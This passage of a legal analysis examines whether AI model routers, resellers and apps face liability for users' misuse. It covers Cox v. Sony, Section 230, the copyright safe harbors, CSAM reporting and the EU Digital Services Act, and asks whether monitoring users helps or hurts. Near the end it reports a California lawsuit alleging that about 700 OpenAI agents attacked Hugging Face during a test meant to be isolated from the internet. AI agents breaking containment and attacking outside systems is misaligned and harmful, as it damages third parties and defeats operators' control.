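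A jury ordered Cox to pay the music companies $1 billion for the infringement of 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit threw out the amount but upheld contributory liability, reasoning that Cox had supplied a service to people it knew would use it to infringe.

All nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement, and that a copyright owner can prove this in only two ways:

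1. The provider induced infringement, meaning it actively encouraged it through specific acts, as Grokster did.
2. The provider's service is tailored to infringement, meaning it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Cox had done neither. Its subscribers used the internet for many lawful purposes, and it had discouraged infringement with warnings and suspensions. Thomas cited the Grokster footnote to show that knowing about infringement and responding weakly does not amount to intent.

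Ochoa objects that the two earlier cases never said these were the only routes to liability, and that *Grokster* expressly left room for others. He also thinks Thomas ignored the difference between a product and a service. Sony sold a video recorder and had no further dealings with the buyer, but Cox dealt with its subscribers every month and could stop serving them. The second objection applies even more strongly to an AI router, which handles every request its customers make. But it is an argument against the rule, which lower courts have to apply as it stands.

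### What the concurring justices would have done

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept other forms of liability. She imagined a customer who tells a shop he needs a new internet connection because his last provider cut him off for piracy. She wrote that under Thomas's rule, the shop can sell him one without fear of liability.

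Sotomayor would have applied the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, in which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, can be liable even if they hoped it would not happen. But Cox's knowledge was not specific enough to infer intent. A notice identified a connection, but the infringer could have been anyone in the household, or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. Cox also sold connections to regional internet providers, each with thousands of users, and it knew even less about those users.

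Sotomayor's approach would give intermediaries a reason not to identify users. A router that serves 5,000 people through one account could argue, as Cox did, that it never knew which of them was infringing. A router that received a code for each user would find that argument harder to make. Thomas's rule removes this incentive because the second router's knowledge would not make it more liable. The rule also removes much of the legal pressure on routers to act on what they know. Monitoring for copyright infringement has become legally safer, but companies have no more reason to do it than before.

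### AI lawsuits after Cox

A lawsuit against Anthropic shows how monitoring could hurt a company under the old rule. In 2023 music publishers led by Concord sued Anthropic over song lyrics that it had used to train Claude and that Claude reproduced for users. They alleged that Anthropic's guardrails, filters meant to stop Claude from reproducing lyrics, notified the company each time a user asked for lyrics. Judge Eumi Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted in the *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025) that these allegations, if true, showed that Anthropic knew of specific infringements. Anthropic denied the allegations. Still, the publishers' evidence of knowledge came from Anthropic's effort to prevent infringement, and a company with no filter would have been harder to accuse.

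Under Cox, that evidence is not enough. In April 2026, less than four weeks after the ruling, the publishers gave up their contributory and vicarious claims in this suit for good in Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026). Because the rules did not let them dismiss individual claims by notice, Lee told them to amend their complaint instead, which they did in May.

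The publishers have two suits against Anthropic, so reports of what they dropped can seem to conflict. The second suit, filed in January 2026, accuses the company of downloading lyrics from pirate libraries. In that suit, the publishers redirected their contributory claim from Anthropic to two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann, according to *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026), a post on the AI copyright blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. They also withdrew their vicarious claim, but Wieduwilt reports in *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling* that they did so without prejudice, so they could bring it again. The surviving contributory claim concerns what the founders told employees to download, not what Claude's users did.

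*The New York Times* retreated in a similar way. OpenAI argued that the newspaper could not prove the intent that Cox requires, and in June the *Times* dropped its contributory claim against the company. It asked to add a new contributory claim against Microsoft. The proposed complaint, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, alleged that Microsoft had built a computing platform "exclusively for OpenAI". The *Times* was evidently trying to show that Microsoft had tailored a service to infringement. Judge Sidney Stein refused the request in August because the newspaper had not shown good cause for adding a new theory, so his ruling did not decide whether the theory could have worked.

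Two other district courts let claims continue, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (2026). In both rulings, the judges had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors complained about a toolkit that the chipmaker NVIDIA offers for building language models. NVIDIA compared the toolkit to Cox's internet service because customers can use the toolkit for many lawful projects. But the authors targeted only certain scripts in it, which allegedly existed to download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. The court found it plausible that those scripts had no lawful use.

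In the other case, a photographer had sent X, formerly Twitter, more than 100 notices about copies of his pictures, and he alleged that the company did nothing. The court distinguished Cox in a footnote because that company had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit provisionally concludes that Cox does not protect a company that is willfully blind to specific infringement. That conclusion may be too favorable to copyright owners. Thomas cited Cox's warnings as evidence that it had not encouraged infringement, but he did not say that a company must issue warnings to avoid liability, and ignoring a notice does not obviously encourage infringement.

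### What this means for an intermediary that does not look

A general-purpose router such as OpenRouter is much more like Cox than like NVIDIA's scripts. Its customers write code, translate letters and summarize reports, so the service is clearly not tailored to infringement. It would face more risk of liability if it sold a tool built to extract whole novels from models, or advertised to people whom developers had banned for copying books.

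Declining to monitor adds little to the defense such a router already has. If it ran a filter and discovered that a customer was asking for song lyrics every day, that knowledge alone would not make it liable for contributory infringement. An intermediary that avoids monitoring for fear of this liability is applying the old rule.

The decision involving X gives some reason for caution, because if more judges follow it, a company that ignores precise complaints will be worse off than one that receives none. But X displayed the photographs and could have removed them. A router that has already passed on an answer has nothing to take down, and can at most warn or exclude the customer. An intermediary that monitors for misuse and responds to what it finds would be safe under either reading of Cox.

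### Trademark and patent law

In trademark law, the broader rule survives for now. The Supreme Court held in *Inwood v. Ives* (1982) that a supplier is liable if it continues to supply someone "whom it knows or has reason to know" is infringing. Suppose a counterfeiter uses an image model through a reseller to design labels for fake handbags. If the handbag maker sends the reseller proof, the reseller risks liability by keeping that customer.

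Ochoa points out that this test is nearly identical to the one the Court rejected in Cox, and he expects defendants to challenge it. A judge could keep the test for trademark cases by reasoning that copyright and patent law share a clause of the Constitution and aim to reward creators, while trademark law rests on Congress's power over commerce and protects buyers from confusion. Another judge could discard it because the claims are too similar to justify different rules on helping wrongdoers. Until the Supreme Court settles this, a reseller would be unwise to rely on Cox in a trademark case.

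The words "has reason to know" suggest that a supplier could be liable for carelessness, which would make ignorance a poor defense. But eBay won against Tiffany because it did not know which listings were fake, so a company with only a general suspicion is probably not liable. Not knowing about a particular counterfeiter therefore offers some protection, unless a court would call it willful blindness.

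Under patent law, an intermediary is liable for inducing infringement only if it both encourages the acts and knows that they infringe a patent, so knowledge alone is not enough. Pentalpha, which made the copied deep fryers, lost only because willful blindness could substitute for that knowledge. Genuine ignorance is a complete defense, but an AI intermediary would seldom need it, because merely passing on an engineer's questions about a machine does not encourage anyone to copy it.

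### Aiding and abetting

Most of the misuse that worries developers, such as fraud and hacking, does not involve copyright. A victim might claim that the intermediary aided and abetted the offender, but two recent Supreme Court decisions make that claim difficult to win.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies had knowingly hosted and recommended ISIS material and done too little to find and remove it. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. It held that to be liable for aiding a wrong, a defendant has to participate in it consciously and culpably, so as to help it succeed. The companies had given ISIS no special treatment, and their services were only remotely connected to the attack.

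In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico claimed that American gun manufacturers had helped dealers sell weapons illegally to drug cartels. The Court thought the manufacturers probably knew that some such sales took place. But they sold to distributors they did not control, the distributors sold to dealers, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers were breaking the law. The manufacturers also had not treated those dealers differently from anyone else.

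Sotomayor relied on both decisions in Cox and compared a regional internet provider to the gun distributors. The comparison also fits a chain in which a developer sells to a router, the router sells to an app maker, and the app maker serves a fraudster. The developer knows that some end users commit fraud, but without identifiers it cannot tell which ones. The router is almost as far from the fraudster. The app maker deals with the fraudster directly, so it can't use distance as a defense and has to rely on not knowing what the fraudster was doing.

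Avoiding knowledge protects a company more here than in copyright, because a plaintiff who cannot show that the company knew about a particular fraud will usually lose. But even a company that knew might win, because the US Supreme Court has said that routine activity which occasionally assists a crime is unlikely to count as aiding and abetting, and selling model access at the normal price is routine. A reseller would be in more danger if it helped a known fraudster get around a developer's ban, or raised that customer's usage limits after reading a complaint, but it can avoid doing either even if it knows about the misuse.

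### Vicarious liability

Vicarious liability grew out of the rule that employers are liable for their employees' wrongs. In copyright law, it now applies to any company that has the right and ability to supervise an infringer and a direct financial interest in the infringement, even if the company doesn't know about the infringement. The Supreme Court did not change this rule in Cox because it had declined to hear that part of the dispute.

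Ochoa notes that most courts find enough control if the company can cut off a user's access, which practically every intermediary can do. Refusing to look does not help, since the Ninth Circuit said in the Napster case that the service could be vicariously liable for failing to use its ability to patrol its own system. The operator of a router that runs everything inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) could argue that it cannot patrol, but it could still close an account after a complaint.

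The financial requirement is harder to meet. The Fourth Circuit rejected the vicarious claim against Cox because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed. But in the first publishers' suit, Judge Lee accepted that Anthropic might profit directly, because it allegedly earned money each time a user asked for lyrics through its API and again when Claude supplied them.

An app with a flat subscription resembles Cox, while a router that takes a percentage of each request looks more like Anthropic. The router could still argue that it charges no more for lyrics than for a recipe of the same length. The Fourth Circuit accepted a similar argument about subscribers who paid for faster connections, because they might have wanted the speed for lawful streaming or games. A plaintiff would have a better case if customers chose the router because it let them infringe, for instance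 after a competitor started filtering lyrics.

It is unclear how much copyright owners will rely on vicarious liability. Ochoa expects them to turn to it now that contributory claims are so difficult, but the music publishers withdrew their vicarious claims against Anthropic in both suits, even though Cox had not formally changed the doctrine.

### Negligence and defective products

A negligence case asks whether the company took reasonable care, and a court can decide that reasonable care included finding something out. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm off the coast of New Jersey. The crews had missed the weather forecasts because they had no working radios. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the judges held the tugs liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device.

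A fraud victim could make the same argument about a reseller that never ran a classifier. The reseller could answer that other resellers don't run one either, which would help its defense but would not settle the matter. It could also say that it didn't know about the fraud, but that would not be enough, because the victim's complaint would be that it should have known.

The victim would face two serious obstacles. The first is that American courts are generally reluctant to make a company pay for a stranger's crime unless it had a special relationship with the victim or the criminal, or had increased the danger. A company that sells a talking toy clearly owes some care to the child who plays with it, but it is much less clear that a router owes any to a retired teacher tricked by one of its 8,000 customers.

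The victim would also have to show that monitoring would more likely than not have prevented the loss. In Isak and Dressman's tests, detectors caught most of the split-up attacks with user IDs but fewer than half without them. Given those results, a victim might win by arguing that the reseller should have tracked users, but would probably lose by arguing only that it should have screened each conversation. Real cases would be less clear-cut, because detecting an attack does not guarantee that anyone stops it.

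Product liability can be stricter still. In many states, anyone in the business of selling a product can be liable for a dangerous defect, even a shop that did not know about it. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is a product or a service, to which these rules usually do not apply. The question is easier for Kumma, FoloToy's talking bear, because it is a physical toy. If a child had been hurt after following its directions to the matches, the family would not have needed to show that FoloToy had read the conversation.

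A router that only passes text along looks more like a service and has designed much less of what the user sees. App makers are more exposed to liability. A plaintiff might argue that a companion app for teenagers was defective because it lacked monitoring that could detect that a user was suicidal.

### Who the plaintiffs are suing

States have begun to bring such claims against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, naming five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, two of the ten counts are for negligence, two are for product liability and one is for public nuisance. None of those five requires proof that OpenAI knew what a particular user was typing. If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, app makers that build on the same models will also have reason to worry about the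 ruling.

California's suit of November 16 deals more directly with monitoring. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a security test that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI worked "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". California claims unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants a court to change how OpenAI operates and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation.

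In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman told Boone (2026) that the state was singling the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. The owners of the tugs without radios could have made much the same argument. The suit is only a partial guide for intermediaries, because OpenAI was running the test with its own agents, while a router would be defending its failure to monitor other people.

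No plaintiff in these suits accuses a company of failing to monitor users whose requests it passed to someone else's model. Florida and California are suing OpenAI, and the music publishers are suing Anthropic and its founders. Microsoft resells OpenAI's models, but the claim the *Times* wanted to add concerned the computers Microsoft had built for training them.

An intermediary can still have to pay for a lawsuit in which it isn't a defendant, because Anthropic's terms require customers to cover claims that result from their users' misuse, regardless of what the customer knew.

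Missing records can also protect an intermediary by leaving a plaintiff without evidence of infringement. In August, Anthropic asked the court to dismiss part of the publishers' second suit because their complaint "lacks even a single example of any allegedly infringing output", as Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) reports. A plaintiff suing a router that keeps no logs could also struggle to find an example. The plaintiff might get the text from the developer, if it kept any, or enter prompts and save the answers. Those answers would show what the model can produce, but a contributory or vicarious claim also requires proof that some user actually infringed.

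## Does platform law protect an intermediary that does not look?

Even when a victim has a good claim against an intermediary, a law written for online platforms may block it. The main protections in the United States are Section 230 and the copyright safe harbors, and the EU's Digital Services Act contains similar ones. US law on CSAM instead requires companies to report what they know about. None of these laws imposes a general duty to monitor users. But legislators wrote them all before ChatGPT appeared, and it is often unclear whether the protections cover a company that passes on a model's answers.

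| Law | Does it cover an AI intermediary? | Does it require monitoring? | What happens once the company knows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | Arguably, if the company only passes answers on | No | It usually keeps its protection |
| Copyright safe harbors | Perhaps, for forwarding text and storing users' files | No, but the company needs a policy on repeat infringers | A host must remove the material; a conduit has nothing to remove |
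| US law on CSAM | Probably | No | It must report or risk a fine |
| Digital Services Act | Disputed | No general monitoring | A host must act or lose its protection; a conduit normally keeps it |

### Why Congress passed Section 230

In the early 1990s, an American online service was legally safer if it did not look at what people posted. CompuServe carried Rumorville, a gossip newsletter about journalism, and a competitor sued over statements it considered defamatory. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge compared CompuServe to a bookstore, which is liable for a defamatory book only if it knows or has reason to know what the book contains. CompuServe won because it had no chance to read Rumorville before an outside firm uploaded it.

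Its rival Prodigy advertised itself as a service for families. It had content guidelines, software that screened for offensive words and volunteers who could delete messages. In 1994 an anonymous user accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud on one of Prodigy's message boards. A New York judge held in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) that this editorial control made Prodigy a publisher, like a newspaper, so it could be liable without knowing about the message. Prodigy was receiving about 60,000 messages a day and could not have read them all. (Stratton Oakmont's founders later pleaded guilty to fraud.)

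Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230. Its main clause bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider." A separate clause protects services that block objectionable material in good faith. Under this law, Prodigy could have kept its screening software and still won its case.

A platform usually keeps its immunity even when it knows about the harmful content. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a prankster posted advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Callers threatened Zeran, and he complained to AOL repeatedly. The Fourth Circuit held that AOL was immune even after his complaints. It reasoned that if notice created liability, a service would be better off not screening its messages, because screening would keep turning up material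 it could be sued over.

Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so it cannot protect a reseller accused under a federal criminal statute of knowingly assisting fraud.

### Whether it covers what a model writes

Under Section 230, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its content provider. A model composes its own answers, so many lawyers doubt that the law protects the company behind it. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the law, shares that view, according to Reason.

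Developers could reply that a chatbot only remixes other people's text, or that the user's prompt drew out the harmful answer. The Daily Journal counters that the remix argument should fail if the false statement didn't exist before the chatbot produced it. It also cites law professor Eugene Volokh, who observes that all human speech rearranges words people have encountered before. The argument about prompts is stronger when the user dictates the harmful text and the model only corrects the spelling.

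No appeals court appears to have settled the question, partly because developers have avoided raising it. A person interviewed by Fortune (2025) pointed out that Character.AI did not claim Section 230 as a defense when a mother sued it after her teenage son's suicide. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* suggests that developers see no reason to risk a bad ruling when they can win on other grounds. Plaintiffs also avoid the issue by calling the chatbot a defective product.

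On March 24, 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg ruled in two suits over fraudulent advertisements for Chinese penny stocks on Facebook and Instagram. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the investors alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false text and generated images for the scammers, and he refused to apply Section 230. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and he dismissed the case because the scammers alone had created the content. Goldman (2026) explains in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the *Bouck* investors still lost in June because a federal securities statute barred their state-law claims.

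An intermediary may have a better argument for protection than the developer. If OpenAI created an answer, a routing service that passed it on unchanged can argue that "another information content provider" supplied it. This argument becomes stronger the more firmly courts hold developers responsible for their models' output. No court appears to have considered it.

Venice would have a harder time using this argument for the open-weight models it hosts, since Venice itself runs the software that writes the answers. App makers that add their own instructions are somewhere in between. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) discusses the Roommates.com case, in which a housing website lost protection for discriminatory questions that it required users to answer, but kept it for an open comments box. By analogy, an app that instructs a model to invent customer reviews would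 probably be partly responsible for them, while an app that only asks for polite answers probably would not be responsible for what the model writes.

A retired teacher who lost her savings to fraud could also argue that her claim is about a reseller that kept selling a powerful tool to a customer it knew was a fraudster, and has nothing to do with publishing. Courts often treat a complaint about failing to police users as an attempt to hold the service liable as a publisher, but those cases usually concern posts that other people read on the service. They are less like a case in which the fraudster copies a phishing email out of a chat and sends it from another account.

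Even a good Section 230 defense has become more expensive to use. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge rejects the defense. Cope warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that this makes it harder for services of any size to end a lawsuit early. A small router might settle a case it would have won, to avoid the expense of continuing.

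A company does not appear to lose Section 230 protection by screening its users. According to Crowell & Moring, a federal court in California found in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) that a website could use generative AI to moderate content and remain protected.

But one of Seeborg's remarks on whether Meta had aided the fraud in *Bouck* is troubling for companies that rely on automated screening. Meta said that no employee had seen the advertisements because software had reviewed them. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use that software and "does not now get to claim it had no idea". Goldman objects that Seeborg did not seriously examine when a machine can be said to know something. If other judges follow Seeborg, a reseller without Section 230 protection might be worse off running a classifier and ignoring its results than never running one.

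### The copyright safe harbors

Section 230 does not apply to copyright, but in 1998 Congress created separate safe harbors in section 512 of the Copyright Act. They protect companies from paying damages for their users' infringement, and a company does not have to monitor its service to qualify. Since *Cox v. Sony*, intermediaries need the safe harbors less often against contributory infringement claims, but the safe harbors could still defeat a vicarious infringement claim.

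Two of the safe harbors might fit an AI intermediary. The conduit safe harbor covers a company that automatically transmits material between points the user specifies, without changing the content. A router that forwards a prompt to the model its customer picked can reasonably argue that it does this. The argument gets weaker if the router chooses the model, and weaker still if an app adds instructions. A copyright owner could also object that the user did not choose the material that came back, because it did not exist until the model wrote it.

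The hosting safe harbor covers material that a company stores at a user's direction. It plainly fits a PDF that someone uploads to a router, but it fits a model's answer much less naturally. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) name an agent to receive copyright complaints about material that people upload, store or make available through the service. The safe harbor requires a company to name an agent, but doing so does not prove that a court would apply the safe harbor to everything OpenRouter does.

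A host loses protection if it knows about infringing material, or knows of facts that make the infringement apparent ("red flag" knowledge), and does not promptly remove the material. A conduit faces neither condition, because it has usually finished transmitting the material by the time anyone complains.

The Second Circuit explained these rules in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012). Viacom and other copyright owners had sued over roughly 79,000 clips that appeared on YouTube between 2005 and 2008. Employees had estimated that most of what people watched there was copyrighted, and a founder had written a report naming shows whose clips he had found on the site.

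The court held that both kinds of knowledge must concern specific infringing items. A company has actual knowledge if it knows that a particular clip is infringing. It has red-flag knowledge if it knows of facts that would make this obvious to a reasonable person. YouTube's general awareness that users were uploading television shows was not enough, but the court thought some of the internal messages might show knowledge of particular clips.

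Congress had said that protection does not depend on monitoring, so a company cannot lose it merely for failing to search. But Congress had not abolished the older rule that willful blindness, or deliberately avoiding a fact, can count as knowing it. The court therefore allowed copyright owners to use willful blindness to prove that a company knew of specific infringements. It sent the case back, and in 2013 the trial judge ruled for YouTube again because he found no evidence that the company had deliberately avoided learning about any particular clip. The parties settled the following year.

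Under this approach, a reseller can decline to inspect the files its 8,000 customers store, but if a publisher sends it a link to a pirated textbook, it cannot refuse to open the message and then claim it did not know about the copy.

Reviewing users' posts occasionally creates legal risk for a host. In *Mavrix v. LiveJournal* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that a website might lose the hosting safe harbor because its moderators approved posts before they appeared, which left unclear whether users or the company had published them. The Second Circuit was more favorable to the video site Vimeo in 2025. Vimeo's employees had watched videos containing well-known songs, but the court did not assume that they could tell which uses were unlawful.

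To keep their safe harbors, conduits and hosts must adopt a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances, and must reasonably carry it out. The internet provider Cox lost the conduit safe harbor in *BMG v. Cox* (2018), partly because it quickly reconnected infringers it had cut off. OpenRouter has such a policy in its terms and can enforce it through its user accounts.

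A service that cannot tell its users apart would struggle to meet this condition. Aimster, an encrypted file-sharing service, claimed a safe harbor, but Judge Posner rejected the claim partly because the service's encryption left it unable to act against repeat infringers. Unlike Aimster, Duck.ai does not teach people to infringe, but it would have trouble explaining how it could exclude someone who returned after being removed.

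### The duty to report CSAM

US law distinguishes most sharply between knowing about violations and searching for them in its rules on CSAM. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a provider that obtains actual knowledge of an apparent violation must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. But the law does not require the provider to monitor any user or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for violations.

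The statute covers companies that let people send electronic communications or that offer computer storage or processing to the public. A router or model host probably qualifies, and OpenRouter acknowledges in its terms that it has its own duty to report.

The duty to report also covers some text. Federal law defines child pornography as images and videos, so a written story doesn't count. But since 2024 companies must also report apparent attempts to entice a child into sex and apparent sex trafficking of children. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him persuade a 13-year-old to meet him. The intermediary may have to report him if an employee reads the message, but it has nothing to report if it never looks.

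A company that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $600,000 the first time, or up to $850,000 if it has at least 100 million monthly users. Before Congress raised these limits in 2024, the maximum for a first failure was $150,000 (U.S. Code, 2022). A small reseller could be ruined by a fine for ignoring one image that its software had found and an employee had confirmed, but it could not be fined for having no such software.

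The law is less clear when a reseller suspects a particular customer and turns off its scanner. A prosecutor might argue that willful blindness counts as actual knowledge here, as it can in copyright. The reseller would answer that Congress expressly said it did not have to scan. That argument is good for a general policy of not scanning, but less convincing if the reseller turned off its scanner the morning after a detailed complaint.

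Congress has a constitutional reason not to require searches. If it ordered companies to search their users' files, a court might treat the companies as agents of the government. Defendants could then argue that the evidence came from a warrantless search, and some convictions might fail.

Reporting also creates work for a company that normally stores nothing. It must securely keep the contents of each report for a year, along with reasonably accessible data that might help explain them. Another section of the U.S. Code, *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions*, limits lawsuits and criminal charges against companies for carrying out these duties.

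Because scanning is voluntary, the number of reports reflects who scans more than where abuse occurs. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Amazon made about 380,000 in the first half of 2025, but Stanford CIS explains that all of them came from scanning AI training data and none concerned AI-generated material. An intermediary may make no reports because its users are innocent or because it does not scan.

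### What CSAM screening shows about privacy

Screening for CSAM suggests that a service can, at least sometimes, screen requests and still protect privacy. OpenRouter says it will screen even zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests, and DuckDuckGo has another company check files uploaded to Duck.ai without giving that company users' IP addresses. Neither OpenRouter nor DuckDuckGo has to store everyone's chats to do this, and DuckDuckGo does not have to identify anyone.

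But this kind of screening is unusually narrow. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* describes perceptual hash matching, in which software turns an image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known CSAM. This can still find a match after someone crops or shrinks the image, and it reveals almost nothing about a family photo that does not match. Finding new CSAM requires a classifier, which has to infer what an image shows from its content and will make more mistakes.

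Text usually needs that kind of judgment too, so an automated text filter would flag more innocent people than matching files against a list of known images does. DuckDuckGo's decision to scan files but not text is therefore defensible on privacy grounds, but DuckDuckGo would not notice the man asking how to meet a 13-year-old. The model's developer might still catch him if it receives the text.

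The conflict is more serious for models that run in trusted execution environments (TEEs), because DuckDuckGo still sends uploaded files outside the encrypted channel for checking. Someone who picked such a model to keep a medical scan private gets less protection for the scan than for their questions about it. Running the file check inside the TEE could reduce this problem.

Screening without identifying anyone also limits what a report can achieve. In its guide, OpenAI advises app makers to link every upload to a user, and lists IP addresses and device IDs among the fields in an NCMEC report. The law lets a company choose whether to include identifying information, and covers only information the company has. DuckDuckGo could therefore comply fully by reporting little more than an image. That might help the police recognize a victim, but not find the person who uploaded it.

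### The EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act protects three kinds of online service from liability for illegal content that other people provide. Unlike Section 230, its protection covers copyright infringement.

Article 4 covers conduits, such as internet providers and VPNs, as long as they do not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the content. Article 5 covers caching, in which a service temporarily stores copies to deliver them more efficiently to others who request them. Article 6 covers hosts that store information at a user's request. A host loses protection if it knows about illegal content and does not quickly remove or block it. A sufficiently precise complaint can give the host that knowledge.

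Under Article 7, a service does not lose protection solely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content, as long as it does so diligently and in good faith. Article 8 prohibits EU governments from making these services monitor everything they carry or actively search for signs of crime. Very large platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, as Villanueva notes, but an ordinary router or app will not have enough users to qualify as one.

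The EU's highest court had already held in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021) that a host does not lose its protection just because it knows in a general way that some users infringe copyright. The host has to know about specific illegal content. A music producer had sued YouTube over recordings by the singer Sarah Brightman, and the publisher Elsevier had sued the file-sharing company Cyando over medical textbooks. The court held that YouTube's use of software to detect infringement did not automatically mean it knew about specific illegal content.

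However, the court also held that a platform might itself infringe copyright if it knew, or should have known, that users were generally sharing protected works illegally, and did not adopt the technical measures expected of a reasonably careful operator. So a platform that refused to look could keep its protection as a host of other people's content but still be liable for its own conduct.

### Does a model gateway fit any of the categories?

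The best case for treating a router as a conduit is that, much like a VPN, it forwards a customer's text to the company the customer selected and returns the reply unchanged. But Article 4 was written for services that carry information across a communication network, and a critic could say that customers use OpenRouter to buy answers from a model, not to communicate with anybody. The case is also weaker if the router chooses which model receives the request, because a conduit may not select the receiver.

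A user's saved chats and uploaded files fit naturally under hosting. The model's answer is harder to fit, because Article 6 protects a host only for information that a user provided. One could stretch the text to cover the answer by arguing that the user provided it indirectly through the prompt, or that the developer provided it as another user of the router's service.

The caching exemption in Article 5 fits worst because it concerns copies kept for passing on to other people. Developers cache prompts to save computing costs by reusing a model's earlier computation.

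OpenAI publishes content-moderation reports under the Act, so it evidently accepts that the Act applies to at least some of its services, but this does not settle whether a model's answer qualifies for protection. In 2026, a German court was unsympathetic to a similar argument for protection and ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers in its AI-generated search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, according to the technology blog Techdirt.

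That ruling does not directly threaten a router that passes on Google's answer. As with Section 230, the router could argue that the content was Google's. But a router that fits none of the three categories gets no protection under the Act, however little it contributed to the answer. It would have to rely on each country's ordinary liability law.

A conduit's protection also does not stop a court from ordering it to prevent further violations. In *McFadden v. Sony Music* (2016), the EU's highest court ruled that a German shopkeeper did not owe damages after someone used his open Wi-Fi to share music illegally. But a national court could order him to protect the network with a password and require users to reveal their identity to get it. If judges treated an anonymizing proxy the same way, they could order it to identify its users even if it owed no damages.

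### Which laws reward looking?

US law on CSAM gives an intermediary the clearest financial reason not to look. A company that doesn't scan avoids the work of reviewing matches, filing reports and storing evidence, and the risk of a fine for mishandling a case. OpenRouter and DuckDuckGo scan anyway, probably because no respectable company wants to carry this material and because the developers they depend on could cut them off for it.

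Section 230 is close to neutral on screening. It was meant to protect a company whether or not it screens, and it does, but it gives a company that screens well no advantage over one that never tries. After *Bouck*, a company unsure whether Section 230 covers it may still worry that a judge will treat its classifier's results as something the company knew.

The copyright safe harbors and the Digital Services Act both discourage and reward monitoring. They let a host ignore what it stores until it learns of something specific, so a host that searches will find more material it must act on. Article 7 of the Act removes only part of this disadvantage, because a host must still act on illegal content it finds. Monitoring makes little difference to a conduit's protection. The main rewards for monitoring come from *YouTube and Cyando*, which favors platforms that take reasonable technical measures,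 and from the American rule on repeat infringers, which favors companies that can recognize a returning user.

All three shields also favor companies that contribute as little as possible to the answer. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) advises companies to keep features that generate new content clearly separate from those that only recommend other people's. A router following that advice might avoid rewriting prompts or hosting its own models. It would have no similar reason to withhold safety identifiers, because attaching a hashed code to a request does not change the user's text, and the router would probably keep its protection under all three laws.

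## Which laws require an intermediary to know its customers or report misuse?

No AI law in the United States or the European Union appears to require a company that only resells access to a model to identify its customers or to tell the model's developer about misuse. Resellers must report child sexual abuse material, but only once they know about it. US law is stricter in some other industries. It penalizes companies that avoid learning what telemarketers or foreign buyers are doing, and it requires banks and telephone carriers to find out who their customers are.

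| Field | Whom the rule covers | What triggers the duty | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketing | Anyone who gives a telemarketer substantial help | Knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that the telemarketer is breaking the rules | Stop helping |
| Exports | Sellers of controlled goods, software and technology | A warning sign, or "red flag" | Ask questions before going ahead |
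| Banking | US banks that hold accounts for foreign banks | Opening the account | Assess the foreign bank, watch the account and report suspicious payments |
| Telephones | Carriers | Accepting a customer or another carrier's calls; receiving a request to trace a call | Know who is sending the calls, and answer the request within 24 hours |

### Helping a telemarketer

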